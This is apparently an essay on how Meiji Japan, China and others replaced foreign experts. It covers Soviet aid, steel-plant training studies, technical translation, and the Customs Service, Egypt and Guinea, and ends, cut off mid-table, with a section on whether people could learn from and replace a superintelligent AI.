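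### New suppliers

China also replaced Soviet help by buying from other countries. Up to the end of 1960, the CIA knew of only one complete factory that China had ordered outside the Soviet bloc, a Danish cement works. The Chinese gave the Danes the altitude and air pressure at the site, which were needed for the design, but refused to say where it was. The CIA thought a government this secretive would be reluctant to sign contracts that brought in Western technicians.

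China changed its mind within three years and began buying factories from non-communist countries. Britain and other American allies had relaxed their trade restrictions on China from 1957, though the United States kept its own embargo. At first China needed most of its foreign currency for food, and from 1961 it imported several million tonnes of grain a year, mainly from Canada and Australia. In 1963, with the economy recovering, it bought a factory for making vinylon, a synthetic fibre, from the Japanese company Kurashiki Rayon. It later bought other plants, including an ammonia plant from Britain and a steelmaking plant from Austria.

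Politics affected these suppliers too. The Japanese government had allowed a state bank to help finance the Kurashiki sale, and Taiwan protested. In 1964 the former prime minister Yoshida Shigeru assured Taiwan in a letter that Japan would not finance such sales in the same way again, and a deal for another fibre plant collapsed the following year. But Japan could not recall British or Austrian engineers, so China lost one contract, compared with hundreds in 1960.

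China also created difficulties for itself. In 1967, during the Cultural Revolution, it arrested George Watt, a British engineer who was helping install a fibre plant at Lanzhou, and later sentenced him to three years in prison for spying. Western companies could send people for a few months to install a plant, but few would have wanted to send long-term teachers, as the Soviet Union had.

China's self-reliance was partly a change of supplier, and the size of its purchases gives some idea of how much. Between 1963 and 1966, China signed roughly 80 contracts for plants and technology, worth about $280 million, or $70 million a year. In 1958 and 1959, it had imported an average of $283 million of Soviet equipment a year for the large aid projects alone. So the new suppliers replaced at most a quarter of what the Soviet Union had been sending, and China made the rest itself or did without.

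China did best where it had both the natural resources and enough trained people. Chinese drillers struck oil at Daqing, in Manchuria, in September 1959, and by the end of 1963 the government could announce that the country produced nearly all the oil it needed. Until then it had relied heavily on Soviet fuel. Chinese factories could not yet build large modern plants for fertiliser and synthetic fibres, so these industries took a large share of the foreign contracts. In 1973 China began a far bigger programme of purchases from Japan, Western Europe and the United States, worth about $4.3 billion. Fertiliser and fibre plants were again prominent.

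Self-reliance was still more than a slogan, because China now had several possible suppliers and could run many of the plants it bought without resident foreign managers. Meiji Japan also kept buying foreign machines after it had replaced most of its foreign engineers, and it used some of the machines to learn how to make better ones. But China was still importing designs, and because it bought a new plant whenever it wanted a better one, its own engineers got little practice at designing them.

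Where China could not buy newer designs, it often kept the old ones. The MiG-19 was the most advanced fighter in Soviet mass production when China decided to make it in 1957 or 1958, according to the CIA's 1961 study. Chinese factories were still building versions of it in the early 1980s, long after Soviet factories had moved on to newer aircraft. The recall of Soviet specialists was only one reason. In 1961 Moscow agreed to let China make the newer MiG-21, and a Chinese copy first flew in 1966, but the Cultural Revolution then disrupted the factories meant to produce it.

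## Which lasted longer, the machines or the training?

The recall of the specialists, the Great Leap Forward and the Cultural Revolution all disrupted Chinese factories within a decade, so the history of one truck or aircraft factory cannot show how much the Soviet training was worth. Giorcelli and Li measured its value by comparing steel plants that had received the training with plants that had not but had gone through the same upheavals. The 156 Projects included 304 steel plants in 20 large complexes, and the two governments intended all of them to receive Soviet equipment and training. When the aid stopped in 1960, 98 plants had received both, 91 had received only the equipment, and 115 had received neither.

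### How delays created the three groups

Even the plants without Soviet equipment could make steel. China needed steel so urgently that the two governments had agreed to start every new plant on old Chinese equipment and replace it when the Soviet machines arrived. Fires, floods and railway accidents destroyed some of those machines before they reached China. The specialists who were supposed to explain the machines often arrived after the machines did.

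Planners designed the plants at Baotou, Tangshan and Taiyuan, in northern China, as copies of a single plant in Volgograd. The Soviet Union shipped blast furnaces to Baotou and Tangshan in 1957, but soon afterwards a fire destroyed the furnace meant for Taiyuan. A training team arrived in China in 1958 and taught at Baotou, but Moscow recalled it before it reached Tangshan.

Gardner Clark, who studied the Soviet and Chinese steel industries for decades, described all three plants after a visit in the early 1960s. At Baotou he found systematic quality control and good steel. Tangshan also had modern equipment, but its workers were "copying Soviet designs and products without thinking" and scrapped an enormous amount of their output. Taiyuan still used its old equipment.

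To see whether this pattern held more widely, Giorcelli and Li collected the annual reports that China's Steel Association compiled on every plant from 1949 to 2000. The reports cover the quantity and quality of steel, the raw materials, the machines, and the numbers of engineers, technicians and unskilled workers. The two main outcomes are output in tonnes and productivity, meaning output after allowing for the workers, equipment and materials used.

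The method compares each plant with itself in the year before its Soviet equipment arrived or was due, then compares these changes between the groups, which cancels out anything that affected all the plants equally in a given year. The effect of the equipment is the change in the equipment-only plants minus the change in the plants that received neither equipment nor training. The effect of adding training is the change in the plants that received both minus the change in the equipment-only plants. No plant received training without equipment, so the study cannot show what the specialists would have achieved with the old Chinese furnaces.

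### The results over forty years

For the first two years the Soviet equipment made no measurable difference to output, probably because untrained workers struggled to use it. The plants that received only equipment then pulled ahead, and after seven years they were making 12 per cent more steel than the plants that received neither equipment nor training. Their lead then shrank, and after 20 years it was too small to distinguish from chance.

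The benefits of training came sooner and lasted longer than those of the machines. Within two years the trained plants were making 7.9 per cent more steel than the equipment-only plants. The gap grew to 19.1 per cent after 20 years and 48.7 per cent after 40, and the gap in productivity was almost as large. The trained plants used about the same number of workers and the same amounts of coke and iron.

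Suppose three plants each make 100,000 tonnes of steel a year before Soviet aid arrives. The plant that gets no aid stays at that level, as the real plants that got no aid roughly did.

| Years after the aid | Neither | Equipment only | Equipment and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100,000 tonnes | About 100,000 | About 108,000 |
| 20 | 100,000 tonnes | About 100,000 | About 119,000 |
| 40 | 100,000 tonnes | About 100,000 | About 149,000 |

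The equipment-only plant reaches 112,000 tonnes after seven years, then falls back. The table shows its small, uncertain lead in the other years as zero.

Much of the early gain came from ordinary routines. Soviet specialists taught workers to take regular samples of the hot metal, which cut the time needed to find its chemical composition from 50 minutes to two and let workers correct a batch while they were still making it. Workers also learned to service machines to prevent failures. Twenty years later, the trained plants scrapped about 16 per cent less steel than the equipment-only plants, and breakdowns stopped their machines less often.

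The later gain came from replacing the Soviet technology. By the late 1960s the furnaces were out of date, because steelmakers elsewhere had begun to cast molten steel continuously into slabs instead of pouring it into separate moulds. After 20 years the trained plants were 78 percentage points more likely than the equipment-only plants to use continuous casting, and 65 points more likely to use the basic oxygen process, which removes carbon by blowing oxygen through molten iron. The equipment-only plants were no more likely to use either method than plants that had never received a Soviet machine, which helps explain why their lead disappeared.

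Foreign steelmakers already used the basic oxygen process, but Chinese engineers had to make it work without help from its inventors, so their work fell somewhere between copying and designing. State plants could also pay for some of this work themselves. They kept a small share of their profits, and Giorcelli and Li estimate that about six years of those retained profits would have covered the cost of such improvements.

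An engineer who was 30 when the specialists arrived in 1958 would have been 70 in 1998, so the gap after 40 years cannot reflect only what the original trainees knew. The trained plants passed the knowledge on by opening schools for technicians and running courses for their engineers. This mattered most during the Cultural Revolution, when most advanced education in China stopped. When China opened to trade after 1978, the trained plants exported about 34 per cent more steel to the West than the equipment-only plants did.

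Giorcelli and Li overstate China's isolation when they treat it as almost closed to Western technology until 1978. China had bought an Austrian steelmaking plant in the 1960s and ordered many more foreign factories from 1973. If the trained plants received most of the imported steelmaking equipment, that equipment explains some of their later lead. It cannot explain all of it, because the trained plants were already 25 percentage points more likely to use the basic oxygen process five years after the Soviet aid, before most of those purchases.

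### Could something else explain the gap?

If officials had sent specialists to the most promising plants first, those plants would have done better anyway. Giorcelli and Li argue that the delays left little room for such choices, since each machine and training team belonged to a particular design. They also find that, before the aid arrived, the three groups of plants did not differ significantly in output, number of engineers, access to coal or the value of the equipment they had been promised. Afterwards, the government did not favour one group with more loans or raw materials. Leaving out Manchuria, where Japanese engineers had worked, barely changes the results.

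These checks make a strong case, but some details are puzzling. The authors report that the groups were on the same path for five years before the aid. Yet the steel projects started in 1955 on average, and planners expected the Soviet equipment in 1957, so many plants can hardly have had five years of production to compare. The plants' output before the aid was also surprisingly similar, typically differing from the average by only 3 or 4 per cent, even though they copied different Soviet originals. The authors attribute this to the old Chinese equipment that all the plants used.

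The figure for that output is also impossible. One table gives the average plant about 602 million tonnes of steel, although the whole of China made only 18.7 million tonnes in 1960. Even if the figure should be 602 thousand tonnes, the 304 plants together would have made almost ten times the national total. A mistake in the unit would not affect the percentage gaps, but other economists should still check the figure using the published data and code.

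The 304 plants also provide much less evidence than 304 unrelated plants would, because they were grouped in 20 complexes, and plants in the same complex shared neighbours, suppliers and probably delays. The reported margins of error allow for this.

Another worry is that Chinese officials wildly exaggerated output during the Great Leap Forward. Giorcelli and Li reply that the Steel Association wrote its reports for internal government use, that other steelmakers checked them, and that the state factories receiving the steel could tell if any was missing. The plants usually beat their targets, so they had less reason to lie. The records of new technology came from different archives. Giorcelli and Li also argue that the government wanted to play down Soviet help after the split, so any falsification should have made the effect of the aid look smaller.

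That last argument is speculative, but the others are reasonable. Exaggeration would distort the results only if one group exaggerated more than another, and the largest gaps appeared decades after the Leap. The Leap could still affect the starting point. For a plant whose equipment was due in 1959 or 1960, the comparison year was 1958 or 1959, when the pressure to exaggerate was intense.

Steel might not be typical, so the authors also looked at the 156 Projects as a whole, using company data from 1985 and from 1998 to 2013. Companies that had received training as well as equipment added 41.5 per cent more value than those with equipment alone in 1985, and 52 per cent more in the later period. Companies with equipment alone did no better than those with neither. These results agree closely with those for steel, but they are weaker evidence because there are no figures from before the aid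 to show that the companies started out equal. Nearly all the companies were also in heavy industry in a planned economy, which the authors accept limits how far the findings apply elsewhere.

Their evidence from today's steel companies is less convincing. They write that five of the world's ten largest steelmakers in 2022 belonged to complexes that had received Soviet training, while Tangshan was not among the leading Chinese companies. But the largest, China Baowu, owes much of its size to a 2016 merger with Baosteel, which had built its Shanghai works with Japanese technology. The Tangshan works now belongs to HBIS, which was also in the top ten.

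### The counties around the plants

A successful plant did not guarantee a successful local economy. *Industrial clusters in the long run* (Heblich, Seror and colleagues, 2026) compared 98 counties close to a Soviet-aided factory with 98 similar counties that had none. The counties with factories produced about 80 per cent more per person in 1982, but about 20 per cent less by 2010.

Planners had not chosen the sites at random, so Heblich and colleagues needed a reason for the choice that was unrelated to a county's later prospects. They used air defence. In the early 1950s planners wanted factories to be hard for American bombers to reach and within the protection of fighters from Soviet and North Korean airfields. After the Sino-Soviet split the Soviet airfields became a threat, so this reason for choosing a site disappeared. Many of the protected counties were in the north-east, which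 declined for other reasons too, but the results hold when the researchers exclude the booming coastal provinces or account for the decline of state companies.

The Soviet-aided factories mostly stayed productive, but other manufacturers nearby were about a quarter less productive than similar companies elsewhere. They also filed fewer patents and charged higher prices relative to their costs. Many had grown up supplying the big factory or using its products, and Heblich and colleagues think this gave them a comfortable income and little reason to innovate. College graduates from counties with Soviet-aided factories were more likely to move to another province, and those who stayed were less likely to run a business.

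Most of this is compatible with the steel study, because a trained plant can outperform an untrained one even if its county falls behind counties with neither kind of plant. Giorcelli and Li make the same point in their reply. Training clearly helped the plants, but its benefit to the surrounding area is much less certain, because the two studies are harder to reconcile on this point. Giorcelli and Li find 17 per cent more private companies in counties whose plants had received training than in those whose plants had received only equipment. Heblich and colleagues find that the decline varied little with how much of the planned Soviet aid a factory had received.

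### Technical books in Japanese

There are no comparable records of Japanese workshops with and without foreign teachers, but there is evidence on written knowledge. *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution* (Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein, 2025) uses library catalogues to count technical books in 33 languages. In 1870, 84 per cent of these books were in English, French, German or Italian. Only 71 were in Arabic. Very few were in Japanese either, but by 1890 Japanese had more than any language except English and French.

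The Meiji government did much of this translation work. Japanese at first had no words for many machines and processes, and a publisher who paid to invent them could not have stopped competitors from using them. The government sponsored technical dictionaries that standardized the vocabulary, then paid for translations. Of the translators whose employers could be identified, 74 per cent worked for the government.

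Japanese industry changed soon afterwards. In 1883, fifteen years after the Meiji government took power, raw materials and other primary products still made up about 80 per cent of exports. By 1896 the share of manufactured goods had tripled to around 60 per cent.

Many other things happened in those years, so Juhász and colleagues compared growth across industries. If the books mattered, the industries with the most to learn from them should have grown fastest. For each industry, they took English-language technical manuals, such as an 1851 guide to running a cotton mill, and measured how closely the wording matched British patents from 1780 to 1852. The match was close for textile manuals, because the patents described the machines that cotton mills used, but not for charcoal manuals. The measure used no Japanese texts, so it could not simply reflect which translations Japanese companies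 had requested.

They then compared this score with the growth of exports between 1880 and 1910 in 37 countries and colonies. In Japan, an industry that scored one standard deviation higher, a typical difference between industries, increased its exports 12 percentage points a year faster and its productivity 1.2 points a year faster. Over thirty years, the difference in productivity growth adds up to a lead of about 43 per cent. The difference in export growth would multiply exports about thirtyfold, which is possible only because some Japanese industries had exported almost nothing at the start.

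Before 1890, Japanese industries that could have used British technology did no better than others, much as in the rest of Asia. After 1890, they did better. The pattern was similar but weaker in countries where people spoke one of the four main technical languages, and on average it was absent in the other regions. It is therefore unlikely that these industries were simply growing fast everywhere.

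Other changes inside Japan are harder to rule out. In the same years, graduates of the Imperial College of Engineering were starting to find work in private companies, and the industries that could learn most from British patents were also those that most needed engineers. The study cannot fully separate the effect of reading about a machine from the effect of hiring someone who understood it. A library catalogue also doesn't show who read a book. Juhász and colleagues call technical knowledge in the local language "necessary (although not sufficient)", but calling it necessary is a bold claim when only one country made the change so quickly.

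### Teaching and written knowledge

Neither study observed a place with technical books but no teachers, so neither shows that books could have replaced the foreign experts. The Chinese evidence suggests they could not have. A plant that missed the training still had Soviet equipment that came with blueprints, and it could obtain translated Soviet textbooks, but its advantage faded. This evidence is imperfect because the departing specialists took many technical documents with them. Clark's account of Tangshan supports the same conclusion, though, since workers there could follow a Soviet design but nobody had taught them how to tell when the result was bad.

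In Japan, books could also reach people who would never meet a foreign engineer. A mill owner or foreman who read only Japanese needed translations far more than the college's graduates did, and there were still few engineers he could ask instead. In China, the plants that had received training solved the same problem by opening schools, but these mainly served the plants' own workers and nearby companies.

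Japan's books probably depended on teaching as well. A translator had to know what a part of a spinning machine did before choosing a Japanese name for it, and in the 1870s most people who knew had learned this from foreigners, in Japan or abroad.

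## Which conditions made it possible to end the dependence?

Japan and China needed more than teachers and books to end their dependence on foreign experts. Even a Japanese engineer who had learned everything a British engineer could teach him needed a Japanese ministry with the power to give him the post. The two countries' histories suggest seven conditions for ending this dependence, and neither country met all seven in full.

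### Seven conditions in Japan and China

1. People could learn the work within a few years. Japan's finance ministry employed 27 foreigners in 1874, two in 1889 and none by 1893, according to Ericson. Soviet specialists expected to spend about three years preparing the staff of a Chinese plant. That was usually long enough to learn to run the machines, but both countries took much longer to learn to design new ones.

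2. The experts taught, and they left written knowledge behind. The banker Alexander Shand did both. The finance ministry translated his five-volume guide to bank bookkeeping as soon as he had drafted it, and 341 people graduated from its school in five years, the first three of them under his teaching. Soviet specialists taught too, but they left before reaching many plants and took many of their documents with them.

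3. The employer could check the results. Anyone could see whether a train ran or a furnace made iron, and Japanese officials who had studied abroad could question a foreigner's estimates. Decisions with distant effects, such as the railway's gauge, were harder to judge. Chinese managers could measure a steelworks' output, but they had few non-Soviet designs to compare it with.

4. Command, money and armed force stayed with the employer. Borriello describes a firm policy of Japanese control and management, with Japan taking full responsibility for the cost. Its main weakness was that foreigners answered to their own consuls. China's government controlled its factories, budget and army, but Moscow could recall the specialists.

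5. Other suppliers existed. Japan could hire from several rival countries, and it still took foreign advice once it no longer needed foreign staff. Shand, by then at a London bank, helped it to sell bonds abroad between 1899 and 1907. China had only the Soviet Union and its allies to turn to in the 1950s, and took about three years after the recall to start buying factories elsewhere.

6. Most of the country ran without the experts. Most Japanese and Chinese families farmed, by methods they had not learned from foreigners. The 156 Projects employed about 3 per cent of China's workforce.

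7. Replacement was worth its cost. A Japanese ministry could hire six graduates for one Westerner's pay, and its leaders also feared foreign domination. China's leaders wanted self-reliance, but they thought the specialists worth keeping until Moscow withdrew them. After that, fear of both the United States and the Soviet Union justified very expensive work on weapons.

### The trouble with two successes

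Comparing only two successes cannot show which of the seven conditions mattered. Japan and China also both grew rice and wrote with Chinese characters, and the comparison gives no reason to exclude those traits. Some of the seven conditions may have been just as common in countries that never replaced their foreign experts. China was also only a partial success, since it kept producing some Soviet designs for decades.

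Cases that went differently are a better test. A condition was not necessary if a country ended its dependence without it, and not sufficient if a country met it and stayed dependent. Three cases, the Chinese Maritime Customs Service, Egypt and Guinea, are too few for statistics, but in each it is possible to trace what kept the foreigners in place or drove them out.

### The Chinese Maritime Customs Service

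In 1854 rebels held the Chinese city of Shanghai and had driven out the officials who collected duties on foreign trade. Foreign inspectors took over as a temporary measure. From 1861 their organisation was part of the Chinese government and answered to its new foreign office, the Zongli Yamen.

The first head of the Chinese Maritime Customs Service was Horatio Nelson Lay, who later raised Japan's railway loan. In 1862 he bought a flotilla of steam gunboats for China and agreed in writing with its British commander that the commander would take orders only from Lay. Horowitz describes in *The Chinese Maritime Customs Service, 1854–1949* how the Chinese government dismissed Lay and sent the ships back to Britain. At that point China controlled its senior foreign employee at least as firmly as Japan did seven years later.

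Lay's successor, Robert Hart, held the post from 1863 until his death in 1911. He told his staff that they belonged to "a Chinese, and not a foreign Service". His foreign staff assessed the duties, but merchants paid the money into Chinese banks, which reduced opportunities for corruption. The service's reports also gave Beijing a firmer hold on this revenue than on its other taxes, so the government had good reason to keep the service.

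Hart taught Chinese to the young men he recruited in Europe and America, but he made no serious effort to bring Chinese into the "indoor staff", who managed the service. In the 1860s and 1870s he could plausibly say that too few Chinese had the languages or the education. Horowitz says that by the 1910s this was untrue. In 1906 Hart himself doubted that any foreigners would be left in the service by 1930 (quoted in Kwong 1979).

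Foreign debt kept foreigners in China's customs service. China lost a war with Japan in 1895 and another with eight foreign powers in 1900, and it borrowed abroad to pay the indemnities, with customs revenue as security. Foreign governments now cared who ran the service, and Britain extracted a promise that its next head would be British. During the 1911 revolution the new head, Francis Aglen, agreed with foreign diplomats that the service would collect the duties itself and hold the money for China's foreign creditors.

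Aglen called the result an *imperium in imperio*, a state within a state, which ultimately depended on the foreign powers. He chose not to recruit or promote Chinese to positions of authority. The foreigners whose jobs were at stake therefore decided whether anyone would learn to replace them.

Chinese politics ended the arrangement. The Beijing government dismissed Aglen in 1927, and two years later the new Nationalist government passed over the British Foreign Office's candidate and appointed Frederick Maze, Hart's nephew, who was willing to promote Chinese officers. The last foreign head, the American L. K. Little, resigned in 1950, at least thirty years after enough qualified Chinese were available. The foreigners probably supplied more than skill. They also reassured creditors, an advantage Chinese officers could not gain through study.

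### Egypt

Egypt was a largely self-governing part of the Ottoman Empire, ruled by a khedive, and it hired most of its foreigners itself, as Japan did. According to Hansard, a minister told the British Parliament in 1882 that the Egyptian government had selected all its English officials except the Controller. The Inangahua Times' *Spoiling the Egyptians* (1882), drawing on a British parliamentary paper, reports that some 1,300 Europeans worked for Egypt at a cost of about £400,000 a year. The average was a little over £300 each, but the president of the railway board earned £3,000.

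Egypt lost control of its foreign experts by borrowing. By 1876 it owed foreign lenders £94 million and was paying up to 25 per cent interest on part of its short-term debt. Japan's first foreign loan was for £1 million. *Modern History of the Arab Countries* (Lutsky, 1969) reports that Egypt paid 325 million francs for railways that had cost 75 million to build. Lutsky, a Soviet historian with no sympathy for European lenders, may have overstated the gap, but even a much smaller overcharge would suggest that Egyptian officials could not check what foreign contractors told them.

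The khedive Ismail gave way in stages:

- In November 1876 a decree set up two controllers, one British and one French, to supervise Egypt's revenue and spending.
- In August 1878, under pressure from his creditors, he appointed a cabinet with a British finance minister and a French minister of public works. *Dual Control*, an encyclopedia entry, says it lasted six months.
- In February 1879 this cabinet decided to discharge 2,500 army officers to save money. A crowd of officers dragged the prime minister and the British finance minister from their carriages.
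- Ismail then got rid of the European ministers. But he had agreed that if he did so without British and French consent, the control of 1876 would revive automatically, as a question in Hansard that May records.
- In June 1879 the Ottoman government, urged on by Britain and France, deposed him in favour of his son.

A new decree that November let the two controllers demand information from any official, speak at cabinet meetings, and appoint and dismiss their own staff. Only the controllers' own governments could remove them. The decree also barred them from directing the public service, but The Spectator judged at the time that their powers were "really equivalent to direction". In July 1880 another law limited the Egyptian government to half of its revenue and reserved the rest for creditors, according to Country Studies.

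When Egypt's parliament tried to vote on the budget in February 1882, the British representative, Sir Edward Malet, refused to accept it. In a despatch quoted in Hansard, he argued that foreign control of Egypt's finances "had the nature of an International engagement" and that Egypt therefore could not change it without British and French consent. By then, an army-led movement against foreign control was gaining power in Cairo. British troops defeated the Egyptian army that September and occupied the country.

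Britain then abolished the control and installed advisers, whose position *Europe and Africa* calls "extra-legal". Egyptians kept the public offices, while a European in each branch of government gave advice under the British consul-general's supervision. The arrangement resembled Japan's in that foreigners advised and local officials signed, but in Egypt an army backed the advisers.

Egypt made little progress in replacing foreign officials over the next four decades. The *Report of the Special Mission to Egypt under Lord Milner*, from a British inquiry after an Egyptian uprising in 1919, records that the number of British officials had risen from a few hundred to more than 1,600. When a foreigner left a post, another foreigner automatically filled it, and experienced Egyptians felt shut out of the highest positions.

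| Share of higher posts | 1905 | 1920 |
|---|---|---|
| Egyptians | 27.7% | 23.1% |
| British | 42.2% | 59.3% |
| Other foreigners | 30.1% | 17.6% |

The mission warned that its figures were approximate, and Egyptians did gain ground in the lower posts. Most of the British increase in the higher posts came at the expense of other foreigners, so Egypt was also losing the variety of suppliers that had helped Japan. In five ministries that needed technical staff, including finance and public works, Egyptians held 31 of the 231 higher posts. The British Library report attributes this partly to a lack of qualified Egyptians and recommends better training. Britain had by then been responsible for Egypt's administration for almost forty years, so it had largely caused the shortage.

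### Guinea

Guinea had never employed most of its French officials, because they were its colonial rulers. On 28 September 1958 France's African territories voted on a constitution that would keep them in a French-led Community. Only Guinea rejected it, by 1,130,292 votes to 56,959 according to Du Bois (1962), *The independence movement in Guinea*. The same day the French administration announced that it would transfer its officials elsewhere within two months. French authority ended at midnight on 30 September.

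Guinea had nobody to take over most of the work. Time's *Guinea* (1959) counts 200 university graduates in a country of 2.5 million people, 5 per cent of whom could read. According to Rivière's *Guinea: The Mobilization of a People*, some of the departing French destroyed equipment or took their files with them, and France stopped nearly all its aid, partly as a warning to its other territories. In Conakry, the capital, telephones failed, ministers did their own secretarial work, and the health minister received messages while he was performing operations.

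It is less clear who was to blame for the haste. Du Bois reports that Guineans argued two months was too short to find and train successors, and that the French answered that Guineans were eager to see them go. Time reports that the new president, Sékou Touré, told Paris to remove its officials in eight days. Both sides can be right, because Touré seems to have wanted to end French command but keep French skills. Du Bois notes that he wanted the Europeans who governed the districts out as soon as possible, while Rivière describes him cabling Paris to ask for cooperation agreements.

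France did not let Touré have both, though about a third of the teachers stayed on under contract. Guinea turned to Ghana and the Soviet bloc instead, and soon had warehouses full of surplus East German cement. A year and a half after the break, Time reported that Guinea still had no administrators to replace the French. The American magazine was unsympathetic to Touré's politics, but its report is plausible, because 200 graduates could hardly have staffed a government, a health service and a school system.

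Guinea survived the French withdrawal and never returned to French rule. Most Guineans were peasants, who could keep planting rice when the telephones in Conakry stopped working. Guinea ended its dependence on French officials before its own people could do their work, and as a result its public services got worse and it came to rely on new foreign suppliers. Touré's economic policies and increasingly violent rule caused much of the later damage, so the withdrawal cannot explain all of Guinea's poverty.

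The University of Zurich's *Gradualism in the transfer of administration (INDTRANS)* grades 83 former colonies and similar cases, classing 15 transfers as very quick and disorderly, 16 as short but peaceful, and 52 as gradual, although the last group also includes countries where the question did not apply. Just after independence, Britons still made up 44.5 per cent of Malaysia's civil servants and 7.3 per cent of India's, while in Burma they all left at once. Sudden transfers went together with violence, which also harms a government, so the grades alone cannot show how much damage the loss of officials did.

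### Which conditions were necessary?

Control over command, money and armed force seems the condition most likely to be necessary for planned replacement. Qualified Chinese were available to the Customs Service by the 1910s, but they did not get senior posts until a Chinese government was strong enough to choose the service's head. Egypt also had many able officials who could not rise. Both countries first lost control of their money, through debts that gave foreign governments a say in appointments. Control need not be complete, since Japan managed its foreign experts without legal jurisdiction over them.

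If a country wanted to keep a service running after the foreigners left, its own people also had to be able to learn the work. Guinea got rid of its French administrators without meeting this condition and could not run what they had run. The Customs Service shows that meeting the condition was not enough to end the dependence.

The people with the power to replace the experts also needed a reason to do so. Egyptians were cheaper to employ than Britons and keen to have the posts, but this made little difference while British officials did the hiring. Either low local salaries or fear of foreign power could be enough of a motive. Japan's ministries had both, while China's bomb programme went ahead because of fear alone.

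Teaching by the visiting experts was helpful but not essential, because people could learn elsewhere. Several leaders of China's nuclear and missile programmes had trained in the West before any Soviet specialist arrived. But people still needed someone to teach them, and written knowledge worked best alongside teaching.

The ability to check results and access to other suppliers could partly substitute for each other. An employer who cannot judge a bridge design can ask a second engineer from a rival country. A second supplier can also fill the gap if successors are not ready, as British engineers did at the Yokosuka dockyard after the French had left. China's bomb programme succeeded without another supplier, so having one was not strictly necessary. However, the programme had priority for money and trained people, which few other industries had.

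In all five cases, most of the country ran without the experts, so the importance of this condition is the hardest to judge. It gave China and Guinea time to recover from a sudden withdrawal, but it probably mattered less in Japan, where employers chose when the experts left. None of these cases shows what happens when a country loses experts on whom most of its food, transport and administration depend. A society that relied heavily on AI might face that situation.

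### Literacy, state capacity and craft skill

A sceptic could accept this history and still argue that the seven conditions were mostly results of earlier strengths. On this view, Japan succeeded because, before any foreigner came, it had widespread schooling, officials who could carry out a policy, and skilled craftsmen, such as the miners who dug the Osakayama tunnel. By a common estimate, 40 to 50 per cent of Japanese men and about 15 per cent of women could read to some degree in 1868. Guinea, with 5 per cent literacy, could not have copied Japan's methods in a few years even if France had been generous.

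A country's existing literacy, schools and tax system explain much of how quickly it could end its dependence on foreign experts. Literate workers can learn from manuals, and a country with many schools can find its first engineering students quickly. These starting advantages also explain some of the conditions that made ending the dependence possible. How long people take to learn a job depends on what they already know, and a government that taxes efficiently has less need to borrow from foreigners who will want control in return.

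It is much worse at explaining who became independent. China's literacy in 1949 was probably around 20 per cent, well below Japan's in 1868, yet China got much further than Egypt, which opened its first railway in the 1850s, almost twenty years before Japan. The Customs Service needed only a few hundred senior officers from a country with a long tradition of educated administrators, but it kept foreigners at the top for decades after it could have replaced them.

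Comparisons within one country are better evidence because the national background is roughly constant. Chinese steel plants that received Soviet training did better for forty years than plants that received only the machines. Both groups drew their workers from the same population, so earlier literacy cannot explain the gap.

Botswana's experience suggests that having few graduates at the start need not prevent a country from ending its dependence. Botswana had at most a few dozen university graduates at independence in 1966. Its government kept foreign officials on, put efficient administration ahead of replacing them quickly, and promoted local staff by merit as they trained. The Zurich researchers credit this gradual approach with building considerable state capacity. Diamonds, discovered soon after independence, helped pay for it, an advantage few poor countries have had.

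Prior literacy and skill therefore probably determined how quickly a country could replace its foreign experts and how difficult a job it could take over from them. Whether it replaced them at all depended more on who controlled appointments and money. Of the factors in the rival explanation, state capacity is the hardest to separate from the seven conditions, because much of what a capable state does is keep control of money and appointments.

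| Condition | Meiji Japan | China and the Soviet specialists | Customs Service | Egypt | Guinea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People could learn the work within a few years | Yes for operation, slower for design | Yes for operation, slower for design | Yes, with enough qualified Chinese by the 1910s | Probably, but few received the training | Not in the two months allowed |
| Experts taught and left written knowledge | Yes | Partly, until the recall | Many records, but little training for senior posts | Little training for higher posts | Little, and some destroyed or removed files |
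| Employer could check the results | Partly, and better over time | Output yes, designs less so | Yes at first, less after 1911 | Poorly | Hardly |
| Command, money and force stayed with the employer | Yes, apart from the consular courts | Yes at home, but Moscow could recall the specialists | Weakened from 1895, largely lost in 1911, regained from 1927 | Lost from 1876, and fully in 1882 | Yes, from independence |
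| Other suppliers existed | Yes | Hardly any until about 1963 | Staff of several nationalities, but under one foreign head | Fewer as Britain took over | Yes, Ghana and the Soviet bloc |
| Most of the country ran without the experts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Replacement was worth its cost | Yes, for savings and security | Not before 1960, then unavoidable | To Chinese critics, but not to Aglen | To Egyptians, but not to the British | Yes, for political independence |
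| Did the dependence end? | Yes, over about three decades | Yes, suddenly and at a high cost | Only in 1950 | Not by 1920 | Yes, but services suffered and new suppliers stepped in |

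## Could people replace superintelligent AI as Japan replaced its foreign engineers?

A superintelligent AI would be an expert in nearly every field, so replacing it would be a much bigger job than replacing the foreign staff of one railway. No published study appears to have compared AI with Japan's hired foreigners or China's Soviet specialists. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, by the economist Carvalho (2025), mentions Meiji Japan, but only for the samurai, whose swordsmanship was no match for conscripts with rifles. The comparison is therefore an inference from AI systems that beat every human at a single board game and from general systems that are useful but not superintelligent.

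People could end their dependence on such a system without ever matching it. Suppose an AI designed a city's water supply. Engineers who could run it, repair it and build another from the same drawings would have reached three of the four levels of independence, even if they could never design a better one. They would be like the truck factory at Changchun, which made one model for about thirty years. The city could also go back to an older water system that people had designed. The hardest cases would be jobs that people could not do well enough, such as defending a country against a rival that still used superintelligent AI.

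### Learning from a better player

Japanese engineering students could be sure that humans were able to learn the subject, because their teachers were human. People trying to learn from a superintelligent AI would not have that assurance. Some of its work might require keeping track of more things at once than any person can, however long they study.

The AI might also change faster than people could learn. Steam engines changed little during Henry Dyer's six-year course. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of one software company, lists three major releases between September 2025 and February 2026 of the AI models the company's programmers used.

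But people can learn some things from a machine that is better than they are. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess only by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for ideas in AlphaZero's play that human players did not have, and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

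AlphaZero represents each chess position as a long list of numbers. The researchers assumed that an idea corresponds to a direction, or vector, in the space of these numbers. To keep each idea's vector simple, they searched for the one with the smallest sum of absolute values that still fitted AlphaZero's planned sequences of moves. They then discarded any idea that a second AI program could not learn from examples, and any that contained nothing new compared with human games.

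Each grandmaster first tried to solve a set of puzzles based on three or four of the remaining ideas. He then saw AlphaZero's moves and calculations for those puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same ideas. There were four puzzles for each idea at each stage, so the published percentages correspond to the following numbers of puzzles:

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | In puzzles |
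|---|---|---|---|
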